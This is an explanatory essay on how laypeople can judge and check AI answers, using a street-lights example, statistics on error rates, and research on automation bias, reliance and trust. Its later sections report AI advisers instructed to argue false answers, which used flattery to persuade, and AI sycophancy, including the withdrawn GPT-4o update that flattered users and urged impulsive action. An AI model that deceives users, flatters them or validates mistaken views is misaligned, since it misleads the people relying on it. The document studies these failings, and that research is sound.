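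Fields also differ in what they accept as evidence. Medical researchers can often test a drug by assigning patients to it at random. Criminologists studying street lights usually have to work with crime figures from places that chose their own lighting, while an accountant can read the cost of the lights from the bill. "Research has found no effect" is therefore a stronger statement in some fields than in others, but a synthesis may use the same wording for all of them. Goldman adds that a research community competing for money and recognition might apply "comparatively lax standards" in reporting results, and that novices will have difficulty detecting this.

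Mixing fields may also cause the models themselves to make errors. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested how the field of a claim's citation affects models' hallucination rates. DeepSeek V3.2's rate on legal claims was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields. The citation's field had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, so not all models have this weakness.

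No single expert can check the whole answer. A criminologist might notice that the Washington study is missing but accept a poor account of the cancer research, and a sleep researcher might do the reverse. Suppose five specialists each approve the claim from their own field, and this raises each claim's chance of being right from 90%, as in the earlier example, to 95%. If the advice to switch off the lights depends on all five claims and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95^5, or about 77%. To raise that to 95%, each claim would need about a 99% chance of being right.

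If each of the five claims is 95% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 77%. That is close to the worst case, because the chance would be 75% if the errors never overlapped and 95% if they always occurred together, and any other pattern falls between those two figures. A weak claim lowers the chance further. If the claim about burglary is only 70% likely to be right and the other four remain at 95%, the chance that all are right drops to 57%. Making one of the four strong claims certain would raise that only to 60%, while bringing the burglary claim up to 95% would restore the 77%. The resident should therefore start by checking the claim she trusts least, provided the advice depends on it.

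### Which tests can a layperson use?

The easiest test is for the resident to ask about a subject she knows. To learn anything about the street-light answer, she should ask the same kind of question, one that requires the system to weigh conflicting sources. She could ask whether small firms should lease or buy their vans, rather than ask for this year's tax threshold. She can then see whether the system omits an important exception or presents one side's view as settled. Such habits probably carry over between fields better than an error rate does, though the tests of invented references are a reason not to assume even that.

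The resident can also test the system on facts she can check later, like the eclipse in Goldman's example. She might ask how much a neighbouring town saved by switching off its lights, then check the answer against that town's published accounts. Asking for a precise figure is a better test than asking a yes-or-no question, which a system could answer correctly half the time by guessing. Goldman similarly argues that a doctor who picks the one drug that works out of tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed.

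Marchal and colleagues include robust falsifiability and demonstrated competence among the properties they want from a trustworthy AI system. But a layperson can seldom test the claims she most needs to test. If street lights are switched off to save money, for example, she can look up the savings but not what the burglary figures would have been had the lights stayed on. Goldman concedes that novices will only occasionally be able to learn experts' track records.

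A more general test is to compare a random sample of claims with their sources. A reader who checks only the claims that look odd won't learn how reliable the others are. She can number the claims and roll dice to pick at random.

If a system's true error rate is e, the chance that n checks find no errors is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest error rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding no errors.

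| Checks, with no errors found | Highest compatible error rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 81% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

Ten checks without an error rule out a very bad system but not a mediocre one. A system that gets one claim in ten wrong would pass all ten more than a third of the time. The 26% is an upper limit on the error rate rather than an estimate of it, and the resident may have other evidence, such as published tests on similar questions, that makes a lower rate more likely. If she finds one error, the limit is about 39% after ten checks and 15% after thirty.

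If she spreads ten checks evenly over five fields, each field gets two, which is the top row of the table. Two clean checks on the crime paragraph are compatible with an error rate there of up to 78%. If all ten checks are clean, pooling them lowers that limit to 26%, but this applies to the average error rate over the five fields. If she is mainly worried about crime, she should use all ten checks there.

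The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that errors are independent, that each check catches any error present, and that the system's error rate will stay the same. Unsupported claims in Google's overviews clustered in certain answers, so checking ten claims from one answer gives less evidence than checking one claim from each of ten answers. If a check catches only 80% of errors, the limit after ten clean checks rises from 26% to 32%. A new version of the model may make the old checks irrelevant. Checking more claims also won't reveal a study that the system left out.

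### How much checking is worth doing?

Checking takes time, and there is a simple way to work out when it is worth it. Let p be the chance that a claim is right, d the chance that a check would find an error if there is one, and L the loss from acting on a wrong claim. If the resident acts without checking, her expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If she checks first, she pays the cost of the check, c, whatever happens. She also still suffers the loss when the claim is wrong and the check misses it, which costs her (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L on average. Checking is therefore better when

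c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L < (1 − p) × L,

which simplifies to

c < (1 − p) × d × L.

Suppose a reader is about to spend £500 on a security camera because an AI answer said that burglary rises when street lights go off. If the claim is wrong, the camera would be a waste. She thinks the claim is 90% likely to be right and that a check would catch an error 80% of the time. Checking is then worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × £500, or £40. If she values her time at £20 an hour, she should be willing to spend up to two hours on it. If the claim were 98% likely to be right, checking would be worth only £8, or 24 minutes. For a council that stood to lose £50,000 by acting on the claim, checking would be worth £4,000 at the original estimates of 90% and 80%.

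L is the loss a wrong claim would cause, so it is zero if the resident would do the same thing whether the claim was right or wrong. She doesn't need to check the paragraph on hedgehogs if nothing about hedgehogs would change her decision. This is a good reason to decide what she will use the answer for before checking any of it.

In an unfamiliar field she may have little idea what p is. If she thinks the system is equally likely to be 98% or 70% reliable on crime, she can use the average, 84%, which makes checking the £500 claim worth £64. Not knowing the field makes checking more valuable when it lowers her average estimate. The rule also assumes that a check never leads her to reject a correct claim. If checking led her to reject 5% of correct claims, and each such mistake cost her £100, she would have to subtract £4.50 from the £40.

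Sometimes a reader can't check a claim and has to either act on it or ignore it. Under the weighting that Vafa and colleagues used, if wrongly accepting a claim is α times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, she should accept it only when its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α). The threshold is 90% when wrongly accepting the claim is nine times as bad, and 99% when it is 99 times as bad. A claim can therefore be reliable enough for a remark at a public meeting but not nearly reliable enough for a decision about medication.

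### When should a reader ask a specialist?

A layperson may catch few errors in a technical field, which means a low d in the formula. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of research on the problem, notes that ambiguous terms make errors in clinical text hard to detect and that success depends heavily on expertise. In law, an authoritative tone can hide a mistake, and the rules differ between countries and change over time. Suppose a patient is considering a change to her medication because of a claim that is 95% likely to be right, and she puts the harm from a mistake at £10,000. If she would notice an error only 20% of the time, checking the claim herself is worth £100. If a pharmacist would notice it 90% of the time, asking him is worth £450, which easily justifies a short wait at the counter.

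A specialist is also the better choice when someone has to examine something in person, such as a lump or a damaged lamp post, or when the patient has found two credible sources that disagree and she cannot tell why. If the possible harm is permanent, she should be readier to ask than the formula implies, because an average loss is a poor guide for someone who gets only one try. Consulting a professional about every minor claim would be over-cautious, and specialists also make mistakes.

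For the street lights, the resident would do best to ask several people one narrow question each. She could ask the council's road-safety officer which junctions have had accidents after midnight. She could get his view before showing him the AI answer, because the consultants in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues did worse on the brand case when they had GPT-4's analysis. To judge whether the five findings together justify switching off the lights, she could ask someone who has had to make that decision, perhaps the lighting manager of a similar town that has already tried it.

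## How do people adjust their trust in automated advisers?

The resident can test her chatbot and check its claims, but this protects her only if the results change how much she relies on it. Psychologists were studying how people adjust to machines in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. Later experiments looked at forecasting formulas and, most recently, AI systems that argue with the people they advise.

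### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", which are now the usual names. Misuse includes failing to monitor the automation. Disuse means ignoring it or switching it off when it would have helped.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and disregard other information, even when that information is correct. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The resident would make an error of commission by repeating a false claim about burglary, and an error of omission by not noticing that the summary left out the Washington study.

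In one experiment, every pilot followed a false automated alert to shut down an engine. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine in response to such an alert, and would only reduce its power to idle. People may therefore be poor judges of how they would treat a machine's advice.

When a machine is very reliable, people may stop watching it. If it then fails, their trust tends to drop sharply and recover slowly. They may therefore rely on it too much before its first failure and too little afterwards, even though its reliability has not changed.

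John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than as much trust as possible. They distinguished calibration, how well a person's trust matches the system's abilities overall, from resolution, how finely that trust follows differences in those abilities. A resident who expects AI summaries to be equally accurate on energy costs and on crime may be right on average, but her trust has no resolution because it doesn't vary with their accuracy on each topic.

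### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether people trust algorithms too little. In one set, the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants saw forecasts made by a statistical algorithm, a person, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus should depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Participants who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

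*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes six experiments and reports that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from people. Participants made an estimate, such as how popular a song would become, then received advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

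Several differences between the experiments may explain why their results differ. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion after people had seen the algorithm's errors, while participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* saw no such errors. People also seem more willing to choose an algorithm's judgment over a stranger's than over their own. The task matters too, because someone may move her estimate halfway towards an algorithm's and still refuse to let her whole bonus depend on the algorithm.

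Neither label means that a person is making a mistake. Preferring an algorithm to a person is sensible if the algorithm is more accurate, so researchers need a measure of reliance that accounts for whether the advice was right.

### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments use a judge-adviser design, in which a participant answers a question, sees some advice and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI, and 20 of them used a sequence of this kind. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

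weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a participant first estimates 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 55, she has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, so its weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight does not depend on the correct answer, so it is 0.75 whether the advice made her estimate better or worse. If the correct answer is 58, the advice reduced her error from 18 to 3, but if it is 42, the advice increased her error from 2 to 13.

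When questions have right and wrong answers, researchers can measure separately how people respond to good and bad advice. Raees and Papangelis describe two rates that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice after first answering wrongly. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Both rates exclude questions on which the person's first answer already matched the advice, because such cases do not clearly show reliance, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out.

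The table compares two imaginary readers who each disagreed with an adviser on 100 yes-or-no questions. The adviser was right on half of them.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the advice was right | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Switched when the advice was wrong | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Advice followed overall | 60% | 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 80% |
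| Right final answers | 50 | 90 |

Both readers followed the advice 60% of the time, so average reliance doesn't distinguish them. But reader A switched just as often for bad advice as for good, while reader B could usually tell good advice from bad.

A single score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people are judging the advice or just following it. If an adviser is right on 80% of questions, someone who always follows it will score 80%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised participants' appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI in general, which helps as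 long as the AI is usually right.

Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for observing what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

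These measures require a first answer, which people who ask for an AI summary may not have. The resident, for example, had no view on street lights and breast cancer before she asked. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defends the requirement because researchers who know what a person would have answered alone can work out how well she could have done by combining her own judgment with the system's. However, making people commit to an answer first may lead them to defend it more than they would in ordinary use.

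### Do people learn which AI advisers to trust?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four preregistered experiments, which means that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. Participants answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. One question was about a person in a canoe on a swimming pool who takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the water. Does the water level in the pool go up or down? (It goes down.)

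Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. The table shows the share of participants whose final answer to the fifth question matched the adviser's.

| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answers? | Adviser right every time before | Right half the time | Never right |
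|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. They relied less on an adviser with a bad record, but 61% of those who had seen it fail all four times still adopted its next answer. They felt least sure about this last question, so the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The students rated this adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. Like the pilots, they did not behave as their stated attitude to the machine would suggest.

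The second experiment gave 128 students the same conversations but did not tell them the right answers. Without those answers, the adviser's record made no difference to how often the students followed its advice.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get this feedback or not, which rules out the possibility that the first two groups simply differed. It also gave the adviser a much harder last task, which was to argue for the wrong answer to a question that each student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. With feedback, advisers that had always been right talked 67% of students out of the correct answer, compared with 21% for advisers that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. This ten-point gap is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers, but the results do suggest that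 four bad answers did little to reduce students' trust when they got no feedback.

All four percentages measure acceptance of wrong advice. The 67% isn't clearly a failure of calibration, because an adviser that has been right four times out of four deserves some trust. But it shows that a good record can lead people to accept a wrong answer. Those students would have done better to ask whether 95% confidence in their own answer outweighed the adviser's record.

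### Why feedback made such a difference

A person who never learns the right answers can still compare the adviser's answers with her own. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people learned to tell good advisers from bad without feedback, partly in this way. The comparison works only if she is usually right herself. If she is right with probability p and an independent adviser is right with probability a, they will agree on a two-option question with probability

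pa + (1 − p)(1 − a).

Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 74% of questions and with a 50% accurate one on only half. But someone who is right half the time will agree with every adviser on half the questions. Jones and colleagues put their participants in the second position by choosing the first four questions so that each person had been right on two and every adviser agreed with that person on two. Participants therefore could not judge an adviser's accuracy on those questions by counting agreements.

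In an unfamiliar field, the resident is probably closer to the second position than the first. An AI's agreement may even mislead her, since a sycophantic system agrees whether or not she is right.

Participants caught some of the false claims. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, when an AI adviser disagreed with a participant on an early question, it persuaded the participant 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But people who had resisted false claims did not become warier of the adviser on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

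Across all four experiments, confidence mainly protected participants whose first answer was right. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, AI advisers were about as persuasive with false claims as with true ones. Among those who were 90% confident, true claims had an advantage of roughly 17 points. Confidence is still a limited safeguard, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

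### Did people trust AI more than other people?

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those who talked to the AI system guessed correctly. Counting every conversation, participants ended with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI, but the difference may have more to do with how well each side argued. The human advisers had to defend randomly assigned answers to difficult questions, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer. The AI system's messages were also about four times as long as theirs.

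Errors reduced the AI adviser's influence more than the human advisers'. On the last question, AI advisers succeeded 90% of the time with a perfect record and 55% with a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. This fits the claim by Dietvorst and colleagues that people punish an algorithm's mistakes more than a person's. But there was no sign that people turned to humans instead, since an AI adviser that had been wrong half the time did about as well as a person who had always been right.

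Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls when people see errors, since people went with GPT-5's answer in 83% of its first disagreements, before it had any record. But in their third experiment, a perfect record seems to have influenced students more when they learned that it was perfect (67% against 38%). The researchers had not planned to test this difference, but it suggests that feedback can build trust as well as reduce it.

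Of the tactics the researchers identified in the transcripts, flattery was most strongly associated with success. Among participants who at first disagreed with an AI adviser, the odds of coming to agree were about 1.5 times as high in conversations with flattery as in those without. Advisers might flatter people who are already starting to agree, which would produce the same pattern. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message and adjusted for how the participant had begun. Flattery was then the only tactic that still predicted success, with odds about 2.5 times as high. This suggests that flattery helped change participants' minds, but only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show that it did.

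Success rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. The researchers told the AI systems which answer to argue for and allowed them to lie, but a chatbot answering freely would often have given the right answer. They chose hard questions, and on the last one the adviser always disagreed. Participants could not look anything up, earned nothing extra for being right and had only five short conversations in one session. Most were undergraduates at one American university, and all the tests without feedback used these students. The effect of feedback is more convincing than any single success rate because it appeared again when the researchers assigned students at random.

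### What does over-reliance look like?

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so researchers have looked for signs of over-reliance in how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to complete a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with help from GPT-4. The researchers had planted plausible errors in GPT-4's answers. They recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and compared these with how many of the errors remained in each person's finished work.

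People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully before starting, and they often edited text after pasting it. Those who let many through skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the AI system's answers. Some of them hesitated over a false claim and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the claim, much like the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*.

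These are correlations, and the task itself may have encouraged copying. Liu and colleagues set time limits that made participants need the AI system's help, and told them they might lose some of their pay if they did not take the work seriously. Someone who copies a whole paragraph with ten minutes left may behave differently with an afternoon to spare. For readers watching their own habits, accepting an answer despite an unresolved doubt is probably a better warning sign than copying, since people also copy text they have checked.

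### When an organisation stands behind the adviser

Many people get AI answers from an airline, a hospital or an employer, and may take them as the organisation's own word. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on this in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, and distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A customer can doubt an answer and still act on it because checking would take too long, or check it and miss an error.

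All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. If a warning label leaves reliance unchanged, studies that measured only reliance often can't show whether people ignored the label or tried to check the answer and failed. Most of the studies also didn't involve an organisation's adviser, so Blanchard and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a familiar brand makes people less careful than they would be with an ordinary web search.

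An organisation's legal responsibility for its automated adviser is one reason to give that adviser some extra trust. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the company responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. That responsibility gives a company an incentive to prevent errors and may give a customer some compensation afterwards, but it does not show that the next answer is right. If the resident's council had its own chatbot that drew on council records, she could reasonably trust it more than a general assistant on the lighting timetable, but the council's name would give her little extra reason to trust what it reported about sleep research.

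### Do people and AI systems do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

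The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were more accurate (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the system was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, two of which appear below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
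|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, participants would have gained four points by accepting every AI answer, the same problem as with the resident in the earlier example who overrode a better source at random. On the birds, they improved on both scores, so they must often have known when to switch and when to keep their own answer. If people and the AI had made independent errors, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Participants came close to that limit on the birds but fell far short on the reviews.

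Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. Their meta-analysis compares different experiments and does not test the cause, so this is a hypothesis, but it would explain why advice is hardest to use well in the fields where people most need it. Medicine may be one such field. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used AI models to identify a condition and decide what care to seek. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources.

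Most of those earlier experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is lower than the 2024 figure, but the margins of error overlap, so it is not good evidence that combinations have got worse. It also rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI system on its own.

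AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent from a different model family usually agreed with the first, though the researchers acknowledge that both could make similar errors. The update's agreement with the 2024 analysis makes it less likely that such errors produced the main pattern.

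In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI system. In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. The researchers caution that other features of those experiments may explain the difference. Dividing the work would at least spare people from judging every answer. For the street lights, the resident could let the system draft the energy calculations and supply what she knows about the hospital's late shift herself.

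## Why do AI systems validate users, and with what effect?

When the resident tells her chatbot about the hospital's late shift, she also reveals that dark streets worry her, and a sycophantic system may therefore describe the burglary research differently. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery seemed to help AI advisers instructed to persuade. Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions, so their tendency to agree must have another cause. Most explanations start with how companies train them.

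### How training can reward agreement

Once a language model has learned to produce text, companies usually tune it with human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to relate scores to choices. It gives the probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B as

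P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose being correct adds 2 to an answer's score and agreeing with the user adds 1. If the user is mistaken, no answer can do both. The correct answer scores 2 and the agreeable wrong one scores 1, so the wrong one wins 1/(1 + e), or 27%, of comparisons. If the question comes from a field the raters cannot judge, and correctness adds only 0.5, the wrong answer wins 62%.

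If raters choose the agreeable answer in 62% of comparisons, it has the higher score, and a system tuned to maximise that score does best by giving it every time. When correctness adds 2 to the score, the system does best by correcting the user, even though raters still chose the agreeable answer in more than a quarter of comparisons. The danger is therefore greatest in fields where raters are poor judges of correctness, and readers often need help in those fields too.

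Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this incentive in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its models. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though people also favoured truthful answers. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Going from 50% to 56% corresponds to adding about 0.24 to the score, so the illustration exaggerates the appeal of agreement.

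The researchers also asked people to choose between a correct answer with an explanation and a convincing answer that endorsed a misconception. People usually preferred the correct one, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The preference model behind Claude 2 rated the false answer higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Across all the misconceptions, it rated the false answer higher than a correct answer without an explanation 95% of the time. Each false answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so everyday sycophantic answers would probably be less convincing.

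Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants and found that all of them were sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. These assistants are long out of date, but the incentive the researchers described appeared again in a much more widely used system.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it on the 28th. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

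OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says the system's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse.

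Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and released the update anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because users may like the model for being sycophantic.

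Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models had an entire section against sycophancy. The episode is good evidence that a company can produce sycophancy without wanting it. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report isolating the effect of user ratings from the other changes.

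### Are human preferences to blame?

Two studies from late 2026 question how much of the problem comes from human preferences. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that an answer can agree with the user because the user is right, so they examined how people's preferences varied with the validity of the user's claim.

In the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries. Much of this preference for validation concerned claims that deserved agreement. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships,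 the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback rewards flattery seems to depend heavily on who gives it and what researchers ask them to judge.

A weak average preference could still matter, since tuning can amplify it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model might learn from many justified agreements that agreement in general earns a reward. They did not train models on these datasets to test this.

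Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared sycophancy across training stages in three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage. The models learned first from large collections of text, then from examples of good answers, and then from preferences. On each of three tests, every model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On a test of social sycophancy, for example, Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% after it learned from example answers, then fell slightly to 73.7% after preference training.

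Human preferences may still play a part. Larger models that their developers had already tuned on preferences wrote many of the example answers, and the small models may have picked up the habit by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but could not test it. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, though some forms of it then increased. Preference training probably strengthens an existing tendency, by an amount that varies between companies.

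Sycophancy can also enter without human raters, because companies now use language models to judge answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small Llama model with rules that emphasised each of 20 such values in turn, and with rules that favoured the opposite values. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases under the first set of rules and 36.9% under the second. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

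### How sycophantic are recent models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, also tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. They sent each model 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with an invented user. They counted a response as inappropriate agreement if it endorsed a claim that needed correction or didn't challenge it enough.

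The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% for the best model to 47.9% for the worst, and some Claude models were close to zero. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. The people most in need of correction may therefore be the least likely to get it.

The researchers then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, as a chatbot with a memory might do. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The rate was only 2.4 points above its original level when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the user's own profile from the message.

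The users were invented and the messages deliberately difficult, so these percentages are not rates for everyday use. A language model did the grading, though its verdicts matched human judges' about 92% of the time. The comparison between models is more useful. The gap between the best and worst models was nearly seven times the average effect of a profile, so choosing a less sycophantic model would probably matter more for the resident than switching off its memory.

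### What validation does to people in a conflict

The best-known study of sycophancy's effects on people concerns personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*) that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, even a single interaction with a sycophantic system made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

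The 49% figure is easy to misread because it appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of affirmation was zero by design. The models affirmed the writer in 51% of these cases, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* also reports. A relative increase can't be calculated from a rate of zero. If the figure is a gap in percentage points, the difference is larger than many readers would assume, because people affirmed the user only 39% of the time on the study's general advice questions.

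The rate also leaves out answers that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected what the user had done. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, a typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 general questions. The rate may therefore overstate how one-sided the models were overall, although suggestions without criticism can also come across as approval.

In one of the preprint's experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most others thought they were in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or did not. Those who read the sycophantic answer rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The effects were in the same direction but smaller,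 about 1 point for being in the right and half a point for willingness to repair the relationship.

The researchers varied whether the answer sounded like a person or a machine, and the effects of sycophancy held in both styles. The content of the answer seems to have mattered more than its warmth. In the live conversations, the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain why people became less willing to make amends.

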